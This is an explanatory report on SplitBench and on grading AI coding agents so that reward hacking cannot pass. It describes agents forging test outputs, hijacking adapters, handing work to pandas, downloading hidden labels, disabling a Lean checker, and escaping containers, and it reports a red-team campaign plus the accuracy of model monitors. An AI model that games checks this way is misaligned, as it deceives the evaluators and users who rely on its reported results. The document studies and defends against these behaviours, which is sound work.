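In SplitBench, `plan` also receives the task's hidden data. Each case has a part that the candidate will see, here the list and K, and a part that stays on the trusted side, here the expected answer. One case then goes through these steps:

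| Step | What happens in the search task | Who controls the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Work | the agent writes `first_above` and stops | the agent |
| Capture | SplitBench copies the files the agent changed, within set limits | SplitBench, which checks the copied files |
| Replay | it puts them into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the program | the candidate |
| Plan | `plan` draws [3, 8, 6] and K = 4 from the run seed and keeps the answer (1, 8) | SplitBench |
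| Run | a small program, the adapter, calls the candidate with the list and K and returns [1, 8] | the candidate |
| Validate | SplitBench checks the size and format of the returned value | SplitBench |
| Judge | `judge` compares [1, 8] with (1, 8) | SplitBench |

The capture step takes files only from the directories meant for the agent's work. If the agent has replaced a system tool elsewhere, the replacement isn't captured.

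A candidate can take over the adapter and return any output, such as a message that all tests passed, but this doesn't help because `judge` expects a position and a value. The candidate also can't pass the inputs to a later run, because the evaluation environment has no network access and SplitBench destroys it after the case.

A candidate could still attack the grader through the value it returns. In one early version of a task, the grader reserved an amount of memory set by a number from the candidate, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. SplitBench now limits the memory available to `plan` and `judge`. If a returned value makes `judge` crash or hang, the case fails.

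Starting a fresh environment for each of 300 draws would be slow, so an evaluator would probably group them. SplitBench allows this, and in one converted task, four cases cover 109 inputs. When inputs are grouped, the candidate can read all the inputs in its group at once, but still none of the answers.

SplitBench runs on Docker, a widely used container system, and assumes that programs can't break out of their containers. Houlamy and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers through a known flaw in the Linux kernel. Such a flaw would defeat every boundary that SplitBench sets up.

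The other limit is an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 tasks taken from DeepSWE, a benchmark of software projects, SplitBench accepts the results that the original test program reports for these tests. A candidate could forge those reports, but it would still have to return the right values for the new feature.

### What 360 attacks found

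Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it. The model made one attempt per task given only the task and SplitBench's general design, and another given the grading code as well. It never had the hidden data.

| | Without the grading code | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
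| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 (16%) | 42 (25%) |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

None of the 64 passes came from a flaw in the framework. Most exploited weak tests already in the original tasks. This attacker got through a framework flaw in none of its 307 completed attempts, which by the rule of three suggests a success rate below about 1%.

The result doesn't cover container escapes or attacks on the network components, though. The instructions ruled these out because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code for those components separately. A single attempt per task is also weak evidence about an attacker that can try hundreds of times.

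Separating the answers from the candidate seems to block many attacks that work on ordinary graders. The researchers also ran the attacker on the original tasks, where the model's safeguards let only 96 of 360 attempts finish. Of these, 71 passed the original graders without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when given the same files.

While converting the tasks, they tried 429 prepared attacks. The original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none, but the zero was guaranteed because they admitted a converted task only if it rejected every attack prepared for it.

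The campaign mostly tested stored inputs rather than fresh ones. Houlamy and colleagues kept each task's original cases and used the run seed only where the original tests already drew random values. The results are therefore good evidence for keeping expected answers outside the candidate's environment, but they provide little evidence about how well a secret seed protects a generator.

### Should the generator be public?

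SplitBench's design assumes that the attacker may know the grading code, including the code that generates inputs. The design treats the seed as the key, following an old principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

With a secret seed, the bounds from passed draws hold even if the agent has studied the generator, because they don't depend on how the agent wrote its program.

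An agent that reads the generator's code can place its errors on inputs the generator rarely produces. If only 1% of draws had one match before the window and one inside it, the window-first program would pass a 300-draw test 5% of the time. If 10% of draws did, it would almost never pass. When the generator is public, the evaluator should therefore assume that a wrong program fails only on the rarest kind of input, and include enough draws of that kind. If the generator never produces some kind of valid input, the agent's program can be wrong on all inputs of that kind and pass every time.

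SplitBench's attack results suggest that reading the grading code helps an attacker in practice. The attacker passed 25% of completed attempts with the grading code and 16% without it. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about 0 to 18 percentage points. The comparison is also uneven because the safeguards stopped more attempts in the group without the code. But of the 34 tasks whose own weak tests let an attack through, the attacker passed 20 only when it had the grading code.

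Publishing code can also accidentally reveal answers left in it. In a chess task, the attacker found the expected answer in a comment in the grading code. The agent that converted the task and the agent that reviewed it had both missed the comment. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have noticed it.

According to NIST's *Background* to its guidance on cheating, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. Blocking access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. When the generator is public but the seed is secret, there is no such list of answers for an agent to find.

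Outsiders can't check whether a private generator produces invalid inputs, which fail correct programs, or leaves out valid ones. Keeping it private also doesn't close gaps in its coverage, and an agent may hit one by chance or learn about it from scores. Still, Budanaz and colleagues' private generator caught 33 answers that failed on the earlier match, which the readable generator never included. Privacy is useful extra protection as long as the evaluator doesn't rely on it to make up for narrow coverage.

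Publishing the reference reveals little when the task is to make existing code faster, because the agent already has a correct program. But it would give a ready-made solution to an agent that has to write the program from scratch. SplitBench's grading code includes the code that computes answers for fresh inputs, as in the `plan` function above, so the evaluator would have to remove that code before publishing the rest.

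Knowledge of the generator can also distort speed grades. An agent that knows the test values are spread evenly can choose a sorting method that is especially fast on such values. The program is correct on every input, so no correctness test should reject it, but its speedup may not carry over to other data. The evaluator can publish the generator for the correctness tests and keep the one for the timed inputs private.

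When grading only for correctness, it is reasonable to publish the generator once an agent with access to its code has tried and failed to write a wrong program that passes. Until then, the evaluator can publish the rules for valid inputs, a program that checks inputs against those rules, and a simple generator for practice, while keeping the final generator private. After each round of grading, the evaluator can publish the inputs on which candidates failed so outsiders can check that those inputs were valid.

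## What a pass cannot show: tasks where fresh inputs do not help

The grader judges a candidate only by its outputs on the drawn inputs, so two programs that give the same outputs get the same verdict, however they compute them. More draws or a better generator can expose a candidate that fails on some valid input. They don't help if the task has only one input, or if the candidate is right on every input but gets its answers in a way the evaluator wanted to rule out.

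### When a complete table is a correct program

Suppose the task is to reverse the eight bits of a byte, so that 00000001 becomes 10000000. There are only 256 valid inputs, so the grader can test them all and needs no secret seed. A candidate that stores all 256 answers passes, and it should, because it is correct on every valid input. Programmers sometimes write this function as a table because a lookup can be faster than moving the bits.

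The lookup table in the first section was wrong because the search task allows inputs that the table didn't store. One attack on SplitBench had the same fault. The task was to write a program that works both as Python and as compiled C, and the original tests used three fixed inputs. The attacker submitted a table of three answers. Fresh inputs would expose this program, but they can't expose the table of 256 bytes because it has no errors.

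A complete table can still break a rule of the task. For a function of two 16-bit numbers, a table of four-byte answers takes up 17 gigabytes. If the task limits memory to one megabyte, the grader can enforce that limit and the table will fail.

A table is harder to judge when the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can work out the algorithm. An agent shows this ability if it writes a correct loop, runs it on all 256 bytes and stores the results, but not if it copies the same table from a leaked file. The two submissions may be identical, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart by their outputs or source code. By NIST's standard, cheating means violating the evaluator's intent, so whether a table counts as cheating depends on why the evaluator set the task. An evaluator who objects to tables can forbid them in the task statement, or ask for 64-bit words, for which a complete table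 is impossibly large.

### What got past a grader that hid the answers

Houlamy and colleagues' attacks on SplitBench show which problems remain when a candidate can't reach the expected answers. The attacker passed 64 times without solving the task. Two AI agents independently classified the cause of each pass and disagreed on only one:

| Cause of the pass | Without the grading code | With the grading code | Total |
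|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in converting the task | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker had instructions not to solve the tasks, so these numbers don't show how often ordinary agents cheat. They do show what a grader that compares outputs can miss. The 47 passes through weak tests came from 34 tasks, and fresh inputs would have stopped only some of them:

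| Task | What the attacker submitted | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Update old scientific code | a program that prints the expected numbers as constants | fresh inputs |
| Count the tokens in a dataset | a file with every number below ten million | a comparator that accepts only one number |
| Rewrite a COBOL program in Python | a Python program that compiles and runs the COBOL original | no COBOL compiler during grading |
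| Limit a program's memory use | a program that prints made-up memory statistics | a memory limit set by the grader |
| Remove a secret from a repository | a repository that hides the secret from standard commands | a search of the stored data |

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors evaluations for reward hacking. It also reports a similar limit in six standard ways of isolating agents and graders. Running the grader in a separate environment closed most of the paths an agent could use to influence it, but none of the six made an accepted result more likely to fulfill the intent of the task.

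### One answer and nothing to vary

The token-counting task has one dataset and one right answer. Giving each agent a different dataset would not have stopped the file listing every number below ten million from passing, because the new count would probably be in it too.

A grader that requires a single number rejects that file but still passes an agent that remembers the published answer. The evaluator therefore needs both a strict comparator and new data. New data is easy to get for token counting, because the grader can pick a random part of the dataset for each agent and run a reference counter on it.

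Other data is harder to vary. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to work out which telecom records belong to the same customer. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels, converted them into the required format and passed all ten tests. Another agent worked from the records it was given and received the same reward. To vary this task, the evaluator would need to generate realistic records with known matches, but these may lack the odd errors that make real records difficult.

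Alternatively, the evaluator can ask for a program and run it on records the agent hasn't seen. This changes what the task measures, because an agent that could sort out one dataset by inspecting it closely may fail to write a program that handles all such datasets.

A mathematical proof has no data to vary, but a program can check it. The evaluator has to control the statement being proved and the checker's settings. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent's proof file switched off part of the Lean proof checker, and the grader rebuilt everything from scratch but still accepted an invalid proof. In one SplitBench task, an attacker redefined the plus sign so that the statement about addition became trivial to prove.

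### When most answers are "no"

If the right answer is "no" on 95% of draws, a program that always says "no" passes 20 draws with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. It passes 100 draws 0.6% of the time. Balancing the answers helps much more than adding draws. If half the answers are "yes", the program passes 20 draws about once in a million runs.

But balancing can help other wrong programs. Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number from 2 to 1,000,000 is prime. About 8% of these numbers are. One wrong program always says "no". Another calls a number prime unless it is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, with those four numbers handled correctly. This program is right on every prime, so a test with more primes is easier for it:

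| How the generator picks numbers | Always "no" passes 20 draws | The four-divisor program passes 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 19% | 4% |
| Half primes, half random non-primes | 0.0001% | 18% |
| Half primes, a quarter random non-primes, a quarter products of two primes above 7 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The generator therefore has to balance the answers and include cases that look like "yes" but aren't, such as 521,291, which looks prime but is 547 × 953. Finding such cases takes thought about each task, and sometimes it is hard even to produce enough "yes" cases.

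An overall error bound from a balanced test also doesn't carry over directly to use if users' inputs are unbalanced, for example if 95% of them have the answer "no". The evaluator can report separate bounds for "yes" and "no" draws and weight them by how often each answer occurs in use.

The task can also require a more informative output. If the program has to return a factor whenever it says "not prime", the grader can check the factor with one division, and guessing no longer works. This makes the task harder, because a program can show that a large number isn't prime without finding a factor.

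### When the candidate can call a finished program

A DeepSWE task in SplitBench required rolling-window statistics, such as the average of each seven consecutive values, in a Python library called narwhals. The attacker's candidate didn't implement them. During grading, its code ran in the same process as the adapter, the small program that calls the candidate, and passed the test calls to pandas, a library that already computes these statistics. The values were right, so SplitBench accepted them. New lists of numbers would not have helped, because pandas would compute correct values for those too.

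This was one of the three faked implementations. In another, the candidate was supposed to make a library reject header values containing line breaks. It left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with its own, which reported a rejection whenever a value contained a line break. Fresh header values would not have exposed this candidate either.

A candidate can hand work to a finished program without taking over an adapter. The COBOL candidate did this openly, as did candidates in four other tasks with weak tests. Two of them gave the Go compiler programs that used a new language feature.

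The obvious remedy is to remove the finished program before grading. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests agent-written code for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, describes hardening its grading machines so that submissions don't silently use preinstalled versions of the same operation. If a project needs a compiler to build, the grader can build it first and run the result in an environment without the compiler. But removal can also break honest candidates that need the same software. Removing all of pandas, for example, breaks any candidate that uses it to read its input. It is then better to block only the function that performs the task, but a candidate may use another function or include its own copy of the library.

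### Requirements on how the work is done

Some tasks specify the hardware, the memory use or the method. Budanaz and colleagues found two C programs that secretly used the graphics processor (GPU) in tests meant for the CPU. Each contained a GPU program, which it loaded while running and applied to the input arrays. The machine's CPU and GPU share memory, so the data didn't need to be copied. The violation wasn't visible in the outputs, but a separate check on device use flagged both programs. The benchmark now hides the GPU from tests that shouldn't use it.

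The grader should measure such properties itself. The candidate that printed made-up memory statistics passed because the test didn't check them. A grader could instead run the program under a hard memory limit on an input several times larger than that limit. Each property needs its own measurement, though, and SplitBench doesn't support all of them. Houlamy and colleagues left out four tasks because those tasks set a speed target.

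Methods are harder to check than resources. On CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and prove it by causing an effect, such as making a server unresponsive. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this by sending the server an endless stream of random data. CAISI, the centre for AI standards at NIST, counted this as cheating because the model never used the flaw. CAISI has since added a rule that an attempt fails if it causes the effect any other way. The rule makes the task fairer to agents that would follow it, but someone still has to check whether they followed it.

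### Running services and changes across a repository

A running service's answers depend on earlier requests. Suppose a server stores values under names. After "set x to 1" and "set x to 2", a request for x should return 2. If the generator sets each name only once, it can't expose a server that ignores later changes. The generator therefore has to produce sequences of requests and send each sequence to both the candidate and a reference server.

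The evaluator must also supply the program that sends the requests. In one SplitBench task, the test loaded this program from the agent's files, and the attacker wrote a fake version that answered the requests itself, with no server behind it. Starting the service for every sequence of requests takes time, and when several requests arrive at once, more than one order of answers may be right. SplitBench excludes three tasks whose result is a running process. It should perhaps also have excluded the task behind one of its two conversion errors, since the converted version never graded the server the agent had set up.

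Changes across a repository may affect many functions, none with a documented input format that a generator could use, so evaluators usually rely on tests written for one particular change. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro shows that these tests can be unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automatic screen flagged 286 of 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 tasks faulty, while five software developers found 249. Some tests accepted incomplete work. Others were too strict, including one that expected two spaces where the task description asked for one.

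An evaluator can use the accepted version of the repository as a reference and generate inputs for the functions the change affects. This catches incomplete work, but it doesn't fix the problem with the spaces, because the accepted version also prints two. Someone has to decide which details of the accepted version the task requires. At half an hour per task, reviewing 286 tasks once takes 143 hours, and the reviews agreed on only 74% of cases.

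### Are correct outputs all that users need?

For many programs, users need correct outputs and don't care how the program gets them. A user who wants to reverse the bits in a byte loses nothing if the program uses a lookup table. A user who wants rolling averages in an ordinary script is usually better off with a call to pandas than with new code.

Matching outputs are not enough when the user needs something that the outputs don't show. A company that has its COBOL program rewritten in Python probably wants to stop depending on COBOL, and a candidate that runs the original program leaves it just as dependent. A repository that still contains a secret is dangerous even if the usual commands don't display it. Stored answers can also be a problem later, because a change in a tax rate would require a whole new table of answers, while a program that computes the tax may need only one new number.

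When an evaluator is testing an agent, a pass that the agent got by downloading the hidden labels doesn't show that it can do the work, because a user with a new dataset can't download that dataset's hidden labels.

### Reading the source and the transcript

When outputs aren't enough to judge a solution, someone has to look at the program or at how the agent produced it. Reading everything takes a lot of work, so evaluators usually use software to pick out suspicious cases first.

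The source check by Budanaz and colleagues flags code that sleeps, reads timers, uses files or loads other code while running. Reading the 54 submissions that their checks flagged would take about 14 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with about 2,700 hours for all 10,633. But a source check finds only the patterns its author thought of. An evaluator can also disable the code that should do the work and run the test again. If the candidate still passes, something else produced the answers. This requires an extra run, and the evaluator must know which code to disable. Budanaz and colleagues mention a check of this type in KernelGenBench, another benchmark for GPU code.

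The source code often doesn't show where a stored answer came from. The transcript, which records the agent's messages, its commands and their results, may show the agent downloading it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several language models review each transcript. The models receive the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that the agent cheated, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People confirmed the successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the system may have missed other cases.

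GPT-5 made very few errors reviewing EvilGenie's contest programs, but model reviewers have done worse in other tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four models on 1,577 coding examples. They caught 67% to 87% of reward hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% to 11% of honest work. The best model caught 87% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. If 1,000 programs passed a grader and 20 of them were reward hacks, this model would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 46 honest programs. Only about a quarter of its flags would be right, so a person should read all 63 flagged programs before anyone changes a verdict.

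Reviewers do worse when a hack depends on the meaning of the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial transcripts that people had checked. On a measure that combines missed hacks and false alarms, the best model scored 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several. An evaluator with many attempts can therefore improve the review simply by showing the model several at once.

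Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking their labels against human ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two models agreed on 93.6% of its runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. Those cases were not a representative sample, so 76% is only a rough indication of the models' accuracy.

Evaluators also disagree about how to use a review's findings. NIST suggests that if agents often break a task's rules, a model judge could automatically fail the attempts that break them. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a review should only inform a person's decision, because the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead the reviewer. The false alarms also support their view, at least when cheating is rare. Evidence the agent can't edit makes the review more reliable. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments,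 a detector that used only transcripts was right 36% of the time, while one that used records from the evaluation system was right 96% of the time. An evaluator who plans to review transcripts should therefore log network requests and file changes from outside the agent's environment before the first run, because nobody can recover these records afterwards.
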